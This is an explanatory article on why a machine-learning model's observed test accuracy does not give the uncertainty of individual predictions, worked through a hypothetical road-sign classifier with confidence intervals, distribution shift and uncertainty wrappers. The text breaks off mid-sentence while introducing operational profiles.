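# Predictive uncertainty over all possible inputs, and why observed accuracy does not measure it

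## What do accuracy and predictive uncertainty each measure?

In machine learning, predictive uncertainty is how unsure one should be about a model's output for a given input. Accuracy is the share of a fixed set of labelled cases that the model gets right. Developers often report the two as a single figure, so if a model was right on 99% of its test cases, they give its uncertainty as 1%. Critics object that this figure applies only to one sample at one time. How strong the objection is depends on what each number measures, and people use "uncertainty" for at least three different quantities.

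### A road-sign classifier

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A hypothetical road-sign classifier takes a photograph of a sign and returns its type, such as stop, give way or a speed limit of 50. Its developers adjusted the model until its outputs fitted the answers in a training set, a collection of photographs that people had already labelled with the right answers. They then ran it on a test set of 1,000 other labelled photographs not used in training. It got 990 right, so its test accuracy is 99% and its error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is 1%.

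| Kind of photograph | Test images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 980 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Snowy | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Night | 0 | – | no figure |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

The classifier is imaginary, but real ones reach similar overall scores. In *Man vs. Computer*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) reported a competition on German road signs in which the best system classified 99.46% of 12,630 test images correctly, against 98.84% for the average human participant. They kept all images of any one physical sign in the same set, training or test, because the two sets would not otherwise have been independent. The gap in the night row is also realistic, since their images came from about ten hours of video, all recorded on daytime drives.

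A test set is a tiny part of the input space, the set of all inputs that anyone could give the model. The winning system in the German competition rescaled each picture to 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values per pixel. If each value has 256 levels, the number of possible pictures has more than 16,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no car camera will ever produce. The rest include every sign in every weather and light, signs with stickers, and pictures with no sign. The classifier returns a label for every possible picture.

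A distribution assigns each of these inputs a probability, which is how often it turns up. The developers sampled their photographs from some distribution, perhaps one town's streets during working hours, and 98% of the images they gathered were clear. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call the input space X and the smaller region that all the training data come from X_IND (for "in-domain"). Training gives the model no information about labels outside X_IND, but in use it has to make predictions across all of X. Their example is a weather chatbot, where users can type anything.

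### Three quantities with one name

The observed error rate comes from counting errors, in this case 10 in 1,000 photographs. The count has no uncertainty, and anyone with the photographs can repeat it.

The true error rate is an average over a distribution, and nobody can observe it directly. In the notation of Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, it is the expected loss of a model h over pairs of input and outcome from a probability distribution P. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, that becomes

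true error rate = the probability that h(X) ≠ Y, when P generates the pair (X, Y),

where X is the photograph and Y the correct label. If the test photographs are random draws from P, the observed rate is an estimate of the true one, and a rough one: with 10 errors in 1,000, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Every choice of P also has its own true error rate. For a distribution of nothing but clear photographs the best estimate is 0.4%. For nothing but snowy ones it is 30%, on the thin evidence of 20 images.

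Predictive uncertainty, u(x), concerns a single input x. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that it is usually what matters in practice, and give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is for her rather than on average. Similarly, a driver approaching a snow-covered sign wants to know how reliable the prediction is for that sign.

One equation connects u(x) to the true error rate. Suppose that u(x) is simply the chance that the classifier's answer at x is wrong. Then

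true error rate = the average of u(X) over the distribution P,

and an average does not fix the values that went into it. A classifier with u(x) = 1% at every photograph has a true error rate of 1%. So does a classifier with u(x) = 0.41% at clear photographs and 30% at snowy ones, provided that snowy photographs make up 2% of the total: 0.98 × 0.41% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 1%. Night photographs have a weight of zero in this sum, because the developers' distribution contains none. At night u(x) could be 1% or 90% and the average would stay where it is. The figure of 1% is therefore exact for the sample and a fair estimate for the distribution behind the sample. As a value of u(x) it is somewhat too high for a typical clear photograph and far too low for a typical snowy one, and for a night photograph it has no evidence behind it at all.

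Real classifiers can have error rates well above 1% at night. Mishra and Lone (2025), in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, photographed road signs at night in six districts of India and used the pictures to test three models trained only on daytime signs. On the eight sign types common to both collections, the models were right 72%, 72% and 84% of the time.

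### Randomness and ignorance

Two inputs can be equally uncertain for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Snow has covered the left half of a round speed-limit sign, and only a 0 is visible. Suppose that half of all signs that look like this are 30s and half are 50s. Someone who knew that proportion exactly would still be unsure whether this one is a 30 or a 50. This is aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for a die), which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. More training data would not remove it.

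Suppose a photograph from a dark road shows a sign that a person can easily read. Nothing about the outcome is random, but it is uncertain how the classifier will handle headlight glare and sensor noise that no training image contained. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would consider the two answers equally likely, as with the coin, but could look up the word in a dictionary, which wouldn't help predict the toss.

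More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with only two possible inputs. All the training data come from the first input, where the labels are fair coin flips. At the second input, the label equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, and the coin flips give no information about it. More training data from the first input leave the uncertainty at the second at its maximum, but a single label from the second input removes it completely. Young concludes that more of the same data can remove one part of epistemic uncertainty, but only data from other inputs can remove the rest.

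Night signs are a milder version of Young's case, because daytime images carry some information about them. Models trained only on daytime images did better than guessing at night. When Mishra and Lone added night images to the training set, accuracy at night rose to between 89% and 94%. They used no more night images than daytime ones, to show that the kind of image mattered and not just the quantity. But the mixed set was still larger than the daytime set alone, so quantity may account for part of the gain.

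Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the set-up. A second camera with a view behind the snow would show the missing digit, removing uncertainty that no amount of training could remove. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, makes this point about extra measurements in general, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two terms have a meaning only relative to a chosen set of inputs, outcomes and candidate models. Researchers also disagree on how to define the terms. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one giving "yes" a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under one definition, because the two models disagree completely, but close to a minimum under another, because only two models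 are left. The distinction is still useful for the road signs, because the half-hidden sign needs a better view and the night sign needs night images in training.

### Softmax, entropy and calibration

Most classifiers return more than a label. A neural network computes a score z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_m)),

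where m is the number of classes. If the scores for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities come to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The highest of them, here 86.7%, is the softmax confidence, and it is tempting to read one minus this figure as u(x). The probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, however. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, mention a postcode reader faced with a squashed bug on the page: it has to spread its probability over the ten digits, since "none of the above" is not on its list.

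Softmax confidence uses only the top class. Entropy uses all of them, and measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + … + p_m log₂ p_m).

For the half-hidden sign, with probabilities of 0.5 for 30 and 0.5 for 50, H = −(0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1)) = 1 bit, the highest value possible with two classes. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.47 bits, and certainty would give zero.

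A high entropy leaves the reason for the doubt open. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that it is high both when the input is ambiguous and when the model lacks knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman have a neat illustration with two coins. One is certainly fair, so heads has a probability of 1/2. The other could have any bias at all, each as likely as the next, and averaging over the biases gives heads a probability of 1/2 again. Both coins have an entropy of 1 bit, though a hundred tosses would teach an observer a good deal about one of them and nothing about the other. (Formulas that try to split the total into an aleatoric and an epistemic part need the predictions of several models.)

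Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Rudner and Toner's example, if a calibrated system assigns an 80% chance of disease to a set of eye scans, eight in ten of them show a diseased retina. Calibration is different from accuracy, and weaker than it may sound. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall frequency of the outcome is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, if the road-sign developers printed "99% sure" beside every answer, the label would be perfectly calibrated on the test set, where 990 of the 1,000 answers are right. But the same label would appear beside the 20 snowy photographs, of which the classifier got 14 right. Calibration, like accuracy, is an average over a collection of inputs, so good overall calibration can hide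 a large error in u(x) for a small group.

### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or outcomes on which developers trained or tested a model and those that occur in use. Rudner and Toner's example is a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then driven in a Boston winter. The road-sign classifier's inputs would shift if its owners moved it from the town to a mountain pass, where half the photographs might be snowy. Snowy photographs would be more common there, but no harder to classify than before. Outcomes can also shift, for instance if a country gives an old symbol a new meaning.

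An out-of-distribution input, such as the night photograph, is a single input unlike those produced by the process that generated the training data. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes a blurred picture of a dog, which is a shifted version of something familiar, from a picture of a bird shown to a network that has only learned to tell cats from dogs and so has no correct label for it. The night sign does have a correct label, and the classifier may return it, but the test set contains no evidence about whether it will. Rudner and Toner note that a calibrated model is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on inputs that differ meaningfully from its training data, so good calibration on the test set does not show that the classifier's confidence on the night sign is reliable.

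To assign a value of u(x) to inputs that nobody has collected, researchers need more than a count of errors. They can train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much the models disagree about x. They can also fit a function to the training data, called a density estimate, to estimate how common inputs like x were in those data. With Bayesian methods, they give each candidate model a weight before seeing the data (the prior), update the weights using the data (the posterior), and measure how much the predictions for x vary among the models that still have weight.

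## Why is one minus accuracy said to be bound to a time and a sample?

Engineers who work on machine learning safety have argued for about a decade that the error rate on a test set does not give the uncertainty of each new prediction. If it did, the methods above would be unnecessary. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, imagine a network that detects pedestrians with 99% accuracy on benchmark data, and suppose that the rest of the car can cope with the other 1%. They argue that the 99% may still be too weak a basis for calling the car safe, because it depends on the quality of the test data and on how well the developers understood the conditions of use.

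They write the problem as an approximate equation. Slightly simplified, it is

share of test cases with a correct output ≈ sum of P(x) over all inputs x with a safe output,

where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use. The left side is a count, which anyone can make. The right side runs over every input the system could meet, and nobody can compute it. The criticism of "one minus accuracy" consists of four claims about why the two sides may differ: the test sample is small, the mix of inputs changes over time, an average hides the differences between inputs, and some inputs are missing from the sample altogether. The claims are not equally strong.

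### A small sample

Suppose that the 1,000 test photographs are independent random draws from the distribution that the road-sign classifier will meet in use. At a true error rate of p, the chance of exactly k errors in n photographs is then given by the binomial formula,

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs out of n. The 95% interval for 10 errors leaves out the values of p that fit badly with that count. If p were 0.48%, only 2.5% of test sets this size would produce 10 or more errors. If p were 1.83%, only 2.5% would produce 10 or fewer. The interval runs between these two rates, and the same calculation gives much wider intervals for small groups.

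| Kind of photograph | Errors | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 of 980 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.0% |
| Snowy | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| Night | 0 of 0 | no figure | 0% to 100% |
| All | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The cases a system meets in use are also a sample. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the main safety standard for electronics in cars, note that even a perfect estimate of the true error rate may differ from the rate a car experiences, because the car meets a finite number of inputs. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, make the same point about what they call operational risk, "an empirical quantity on the test set". By "test set" they mean the cases the system meets in use, not the developers' photographs. A car that passes 100 signs with a true error rate of exactly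 1% has a 37% chance of making no errors and an 8% chance of making three or more.

None of this is a reason to distrust the error rate. Statisticians have long known how to calculate such intervals, and a developer who reports "1%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8%" has answered most of the objection about sample size. The objection still applies to a figure of 1% reported without an interval, particularly for small groups such as the snowy photographs.

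Herd and Burton went further with a real classifier. They trained a network on the German road-sign images and looked at the 480 test photographs of construction signs, which matter because a car's automatic highway driving should hand control back to the driver at roadworks. The network recognised 470 of them, or 98%. For the true share they report a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1%, and they suggest assuming the lower end. (Their formula actually gives about 96.2% to 98.9% at the 95% level. The wider interval is the one it gives at 99%.)

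Herd and Burton then tried to add doubts that a count of errors leaves out. They used subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with uncertain beliefs, in which 470 successes and 10 failures become three numbers that add up to one: a belief of 470/482 = 0.975, a disbelief of 10/482 = 0.021 and an uncommitted remainder of 2/482 = 0.004. To include another doubt, such as one about the network's calibration, they multiplied the belief and the disbelief by a factor below one and added the difference to the remainder. The calibration was good, so the factor was 0.995, but the lower end of the interval still fell to 94%. Another factor represented the share of relevant road conditions that the test data cover, which they assumed instead of measuring. When they assumed that 10% of conditions were missing, the lower end fell to 70%.

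Herd and Burton conclude that a cautious user should assume a recognition rate of 94% at most. The calibration step is questionable, since the network's confidence in its answers does not change the fact that 470 of them were right. Herd and Burton themselves want more empirical work on whether such numbers capture the actual statistical uncertainty. It seems safer to read the 94% as a degree of caution than as an estimate. The steep fall when conditions are missing is more informative, because it suggests that gaps in the data can matter far more than the number of photographs.

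### Failures too rare to test for

Sample size becomes a much harder problem when the acceptable failure rate is very low. A test without errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that a perfect result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

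The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the road-sign classifier had got all 1,000 photographs right, its developers could have claimed only that its error rate was below 0.3%. To show a rate below one in a million, they would need about 3 million independent photographs with no errors, or about 4.7 million if there were one error.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued in 1993 that testing cannot show the very low failure rates that people demand of critical software. The standard example is an aircraft system that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need more than 300 years.

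Self-driving cars have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a crash that killed the driver of a self-driving car, the first such death in 130 million miles. By the same rule, 130 million miles without a death would have excluded only death rates above about one per 43 million miles.

The rule is also optimistic, because it assumes that the cases are independent and the model doesn't change. Thirty photographs of one sign, taken as a car drives past, contain much less information than photographs of 30 different signs. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network each time, even on the same training set, which makes earlier safety assessments hard to reuse. On a strict reading, every update to the classifier would reset the count of error-free photographs to zero.

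This part of the criticism follows from arithmetic, and it applies to anything tested by counting failures. A few thousand photographs can support a claim of 99% accuracy, but anyone who claims a failure rate of one in a million after a test of ordinary size must be relying on something besides the test, such as an assumption about how the model works.

### A changing mix of inputs

An error rate applies to a particular distribution of inputs, so it goes out of date when that distribution changes, not merely because time passes. A half-hour drive from the town to the mountain pass can make the 1% figure obsolete sooner than a decade of unchanged weather would.

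If a share s of the photographs is snowy, the expected error rate of the road-sign classifier is

(1 − s) × 0.4% + s × 30%.

The formula gives 1% for the test set, where 2% of images are snowy, and 15.2% for the mountain pass, where 50% are. The second figure is rough because it depends mainly on 20 snowy images. Putting the two ends of their interval into the formula gives a range of about 6% to 27%.

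The mix of inputs can also change which of two classifiers is better. Suppose that a rival makes errors on 1.5% of clear photographs and 10% of snowy ones. On the test set from town, where 2% of photographs are snowy, its error rate is 1.7% against the original's 1%, so a developer choosing by accuracy there would pick the original. But the rival does better wherever snow makes up more than about 5% of the photographs, and on the pass its error rate would be 5.8% against the original's 15.2%.

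Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, use a separate term, operational error, for a model's error rate in open-world use, and warn that it can be higher than the error rate on the test set. They call accuracy on large test sets an important measure but "definitely insufficient" for safety-critical applications, because real-world examples may differ from the test set. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine learning has traditionally assumed a single distribution that never changes, and the resulting algorithms break down when it changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

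How much accuracy falls depends on what changes. A switch from day to night can lower it a lot, as it did for Mishra and Lone's daytime models, while a different camera or a new housing estate might hardly affect it.

The National Academies suggest dividing a task into scenarios, recording how severe the harm could be in each, and training a model to keep the risk below a set limit across a range of possible mixes of those scenarios. For the road signs, the range might run from no snow to nothing but snow, so the assessment would have to include the original classifier's 30%. The National Academies also note that a model that has to be robust to every mix may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

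A change in the mix may be the easiest of the four problems to repair. If the owners know the new share of snow, they can reweight the old results without taking new photographs. If not, they can repeat the test. A classifier with a true error rate of 1% makes five or more errors on 100 photographs only about once in 300 tests, while one with an error rate of 15% almost always does. So the owners would discover the problem if they collected and labelled 100 photographs from the pass.

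Some systems receive the right answers automatically. The National Academies cite models that predict where cars and pedestrians will move, since the actual paths are known a few seconds later. A road-sign classifier has no such feedback, so its owners would have to pay people to label the photographs. Meanwhile the errors would continue, and no one could detect them from the old figure of 1%.

### One figure for easy and hard inputs

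More and fresher photographs would improve the error rate as an estimate, but it would still be an average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman express the difference between an average and a guarantee for the individual case in terms of coverage. Suppose that a model returns a set of possible labels, C(X), instead of a single one. Marginal coverage of 99% means that

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 99%,

where the probability is an average over inputs and outcomes together. Conditional coverage means that

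P(Y is in C(X), given that X = x) ≥ 99% for almost every input x.

A model with conditional coverage always has marginal coverage, but a model can have marginal coverage without conditional coverage. If the road-sign classifier's single answer counts as a set with one member, the classifier has 99% marginal coverage on the test set. It almost certainly lacks conditional coverage, because its error rate on snowy photographs averages 30%, so some of them must have a chance of error far above 1%.

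Average error matters less when a system makes only a few decisions and each has serious consequences. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a diagnostic model that doctors will use on only a handful of patients, and argues that its maximum error matters more than its average. The model's good results on other patients don't help a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms.

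Averages can also hide differences in how much harm errors cause. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that loss functions in machine learning usually measure an abstract distance between the predicted and the correct answer, whereas the harm from an error may be serious for some inputs and trivial for others. The road-sign classifier's error rate counts a missed stop sign at a busy junction the same as a parking sign mistaken for another parking sign. This defect is easier to correct than the others because developers can weight each error by its harm before averaging, though the result would still be an average over inputs.

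Even a very high average accuracy can conceal a lot of inconsistency, as recent language models show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants of a question, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest scored 80.5%.

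The gap shows how the errors were spread. If each model had always failed the same few groups of questions and always passed the rest, the stricter score would also have been 96% to 98%. The errors must have been spread over more groups than that, so that a model could answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on another try or in a slightly different version. Part of the drop comes from requiring every try to succeed, since four independent tries with a 97% chance each all succeed only 89% of the time. A user who relies on the model for repeated work still needs to know this, and the single-try score does not make it obvious. Also, 73% of the errors were in visual perception, so a user who asked only about text would have seen a much more reliable model than one who asked about pictures.

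These scores also depend on the sample. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The 96% to 98% is therefore accuracy on questions known to have caused errors, and the same models would presumably do better on easy questions not selected this way.

### Inputs missing from the test set

Night photographs contribute nothing to the road-sign classifier's error rate. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe this kind of gap using decision theory's distinction between risk and epistemic uncertainty. With risk, the outcome is unknown but its probability distribution is known, so one can calculate an expected loss. With epistemic uncertainty, the distribution is also at least partly unknown. They define safety as reducing both, for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. They acknowledge that some decision theorists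 reject the distinction and think probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. Even on that view, the probability for a night photograph would have to come from somewhere other than the test results.

They describe two ways data can be missing. The developers may have sampled from the wrong distribution, possibly with no way to identify the right one. Or they may have sampled from the right distribution but drawn no examples from some regions of the input space because those regions are so improbable. In such a region, the model's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into that type of model about how to extend a pattern beyond the data.

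The difference between the two matters for the error rate. Suppose that one photograph in 10,000 shows a sign half covered by a sticker. About 90% of random test sets of 1,000 photographs will contain no such sign. But if the photographs are random draws from actual use, the interval of 0.5% to 1.8% already allows for this, because it is an interval for the error rate over the whole distribution, including signs with stickers. Signs this rare can add at most 0.01 percentage points to that rate. Their absence from the test set is then a problem for a driver who meets such a sign, but it hardly affects the average. It is also a problem for the system's owner if the rare cases are the dangerous ones. Salay and colleagues think this is common, and warn that a training set may under-represent safety-critical cases even when it is representative overall. The same would be true of a representative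 test set.

The night photographs are a different matter, because the developers collected theirs only by day. If a fifth of the photographs in actual use come from the night and the rest resemble the test set, the overall error rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × (error rate at night).

The error rate at night could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the total could be anything from 0.8% to 20.8%. Taking more photographs by day would make the 1% more precise but barely narrow this range. Mishra and Lone's daytime models had error rates of 16% to 28% at night. At those rates, the total would be between 4% and 6.4%, several times the advertised figure and well outside its 95% interval.

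Developers can look for gaps of this kind before they have any labels. Herd and Burton describe a method in which engineers list the conditions a system should handle and check how many combinations of them occur in the data. Their example list includes four times of day and five road surface states, which make 20 pairs. A test set without night photographs misses at least five of these pairs. The method can only find gaps in the conditions on the list, so if the engineers never thought of stickers, it would not show that the data lacks them. Rudner and Toner consider a shift fairly easy to manage when developers can foresee it, as with the weather in Boston, but they think that in most cases it is impossible to know in advance what unexpected situations a system will encounter.

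The fourth claim seems the most serious. A larger sample helps with the first, repeating the test helps with the second, and reporting results separately for each group helps with the third, at least where groups are large enough. But any figure for inputs that nobody has sampled has to rest on an assumption about how they relate to the sampled inputs. The no-free-lunch theorem is a similar result about learning in general.

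### The case for the error rate

The same argument can be used to defend the error rate. Every method that assigns an uncertainty to unsampled inputs needs assumptions about the model or the world, while an error rate on held-out data needs very few. The test cases must be independent draws from the distribution of interest, their labels must be right, and the developers must not have used them to train or choose the model. No assumptions about the inside of the model are needed, so the binomial interval is equally valid for a network with a billion parameters and for a person guessing. Anyone with the photographs can repeat the count, and if a developer's claim is false, testing on more photographs will probably reveal that. Checking a stated uncertainty for one photograph is much harder, because the answer to that photograph is either correct or incorrect.

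The average is also the right quantity for many purposes. Varshney distinguishes two types of machine learning application. In the first, which includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, errors can do serious harm, the training data may not be representative, and a system may make only a few predictions. In the second, which includes choosing the top news story on a web portal, errors do little harm and developers can measure average performance over millions or billions of clicks. He thinks minimising the average loss is sufficient for the second type. Some people have good reasons to want an average even in the first. For instance, the payments made by an insurer that covers a large fleet of cars depend on the total number of crashes.

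Mohseni and colleagues write that people rely on test accuracy partly because they lack techniques for verifying deep neural networks, meaning for proving that a network behaves correctly over a whole region of inputs. The National Academies report that researchers still evaluate such proofs on small image collections, and that the methods are orders of magnitude behind the perception models in current use. The proofs also tend to cover simple changes to an image, and a change in the weather often cannot be described that way.

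The critics would keep the error rate, but they dispute inferring something about the next input from a measured average. The arguments for the error rate do not support that inference. Salay and colleagues want engineers to assume that a learned component will sometimes fail and to design the rest of the system accordingly, for example by adding a second recogniser with a different model and different training data. Herd and Burton keep the measured rate as their primary evidence and add other evidence to it.

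Lawmakers have so far relied on declared accuracy. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for such a system must state its level of accuracy and the measure used, and the system must keep an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its lifecycle. The lifecycle requirement addresses change over time, at least in principle. The Commission's *Recital 74* page, from the Act's preamble, relates the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose, so a test by day would be poor evidence for a product meant for use at night. But the duty to declare accuracy does not in itself require an uncertainty for each input, and a provider could apparently meet it with an average.

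These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that providers could use to show compliance. By October 2026 these bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

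## Can observed errors be made to say more about other inputs?

The road-sign developers know which 10 of their 1,000 photographs the model got wrong and what the weather was like. Several methods use such details to draw conclusions about other inputs from the errors, mostly without looking inside the model. Developers can learn more from any of these methods than from the 1% error rate alone, but they need information or assumptions beyond the error count.

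### An error rate for each situation

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, call it a "naïve approach" to use the overall test error rate as the uncertainty of every output. The alternative that they applied comes from Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, who used traffic sign recognition as their example. An uncertainty wrapper is separate software around a finished model that attaches an uncertainty to each output, depending on the situation. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how engineers build one:

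1. They list factors that could make an input harder, such as rain or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each factor during operation. For rain, this could be a rain sensor or a second network that detects rain in the picture.
2. They run the model on labelled cases and fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these factors. The tree sorts the cases into groups with similar error rates.
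3. They run the model on fresh labelled cases that represent the intended use, and count the errors in each group. The group's uncertainty is an upper confidence limit for its error rate, not the observed rate.
4. They add a check that the input is within the model's intended scope, for example by comparing the car's GPS position with the region the model was built for.

Step 3 needs fresh cases because the tree was fitted to chance clusters of errors in the old ones, so reusing them would exaggerate the differences between groups. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a sign as a speed limit of 50 with 99.99% confidence. The wrapper's upper bound on the uncertainty is 0.3% on a dry road in Germany and 2.1% in rain. In New York, which is outside the intended scope, the upper bound is 100%.

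For the road-sign classifier, a tree with one question about snow would produce two groups. Six errors in 20 snowy photographs give an interval of roughly 12% to 54%, so the wrapper would assign an uncertainty of 54% to every snowy sign and 1.0% to every clear one. It would have no separate figure for night, and if nobody thought of darkness as a factor, a night photograph without snow would be put in the clear group and get 1.0%. It would get 100% only if the scope check included a light sensor or a clock. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* shows with the German road-sign images that such checks can also be built from data, but someone still has to decide what to compare.

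With many groups, some of the limits will probably be wrong by chance. Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of a wrong interval by the number of groups. With two groups, the snowy interval widens to about 10% to 57%. They group inputs by the network's softmax confidence, and their guarantee formally covers every possible input x at once. But it treats all inputs in a group as sharing one true rate, so it covers only each group's overall rate, and a group of mostly easy inputs can still include a very hard one. They state that the guarantee does not cover changes in the distribution of inputs.

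Jöckel and colleagues tested wrappers on small networks that recognise types of blood cell. They scored the uncertainties with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (0 or 1), where lower is better. For lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells, always stating the overall error rate would have scored 0.00468. A basic wrapper scored 0.00311, and one that also used the network's answer scored 0.00279, about 40% better than the single rate. So local error rates can be an improvement, at least when there is plenty of data. They had 2.3 million cells for step 3, though these came from only 33 donors, and cells from one donor are hardly independent. They removed any group with fewer than 200 cells (50 for the other cell types). By either rule, 20 snowy photographs would be too few to form a group.

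The estimated uncertainty can also jump at the boundary between groups. In a simplified tree for pedestrian detection, Gerber and colleagues show an uncertainty of 21% for a pedestrian 15.4 metres away and at least 39% for one 15.5 metres away. They tried five smoother replacements for the tree. Random forests, which average many trees, had the most promising Brier scores, but they were slower and harder for a person to check.

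### Reweighting the old test results

An owner who wants one figure for a new place can reweight the old test results. Each test photograph x gets a weight,

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_test(x),

which is how many times as common such a photograph is in use as in the test set. The estimated error rate in use is then

(w(x_1) × e_1 + w(x_2) × e_2 + … + w(x_n) × e_n) / n,

where e_i is 1 if the classifier got photograph i wrong and 0 if it got it right. This is importance weighting. On the mountain pass, where half the photographs are snowy, a snowy photograph has a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25 and a clear one has a weight of 0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.51. The estimate is (4 × 0.51 + 6 × 25)/1,000 = 15.2%, the same figure that came from mixing the two error rates directly. The advantage of weights is that they also work when inputs differ in many ways at once and don't fall into neat groups.

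The formula is valid under covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input does not. If the right answers change too, the formula fails. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the covariate shift assumption to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

Weighting also costs precision. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size,

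(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (980 × 0.51² + 20 × 25²) ≈ 78.

The 1,000 photographs from town are therefore only as informative as about 78 photographs from the pass. Nearly all of the 15.2% comes from six errors on snowy photographs, and a seventh would have added 2.5 percentage points. Photographing and labeling 100 signs on the pass would be better for an owner who can afford it.

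The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) reports experiments in which weighting the training data produced poor models even with the true weights, mainly because the effective sample was small. Using fewer features helped. In practice the weights are also unknown, and a common way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. This requires photographs from the new place but no labels for them.

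For night photographs the weight is undefined, because its denominator, P_test(x), is zero. The calculation still runs, because it only uses photographs in the test set, so the problem is easy to miss. In the earlier case, where a fifth of the photographs in use were taken at night, every test photograph has a weight of 0.8. The formula then gives an error rate of 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%, which is right only if the classifier makes no mistakes at night. Some versions divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n and give 1%, which would be the true rate if the classifier did equally well at night and by day. Theorems about weighting exclude this case by assumption. *KMM-CP* (2026), for instance, requires that any set of inputs with a positive probability in use also has a positive probability in the labelled data.

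### Cells and operational profiles

Weighting by weather treats all snowy photographs alike. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use much smaller groups. They start from the operational profile, a software engineering term for the probabilities with which different inputs occur in actual use. They then divide the input space into m small cells and write the chance of misclassifying the next random input as

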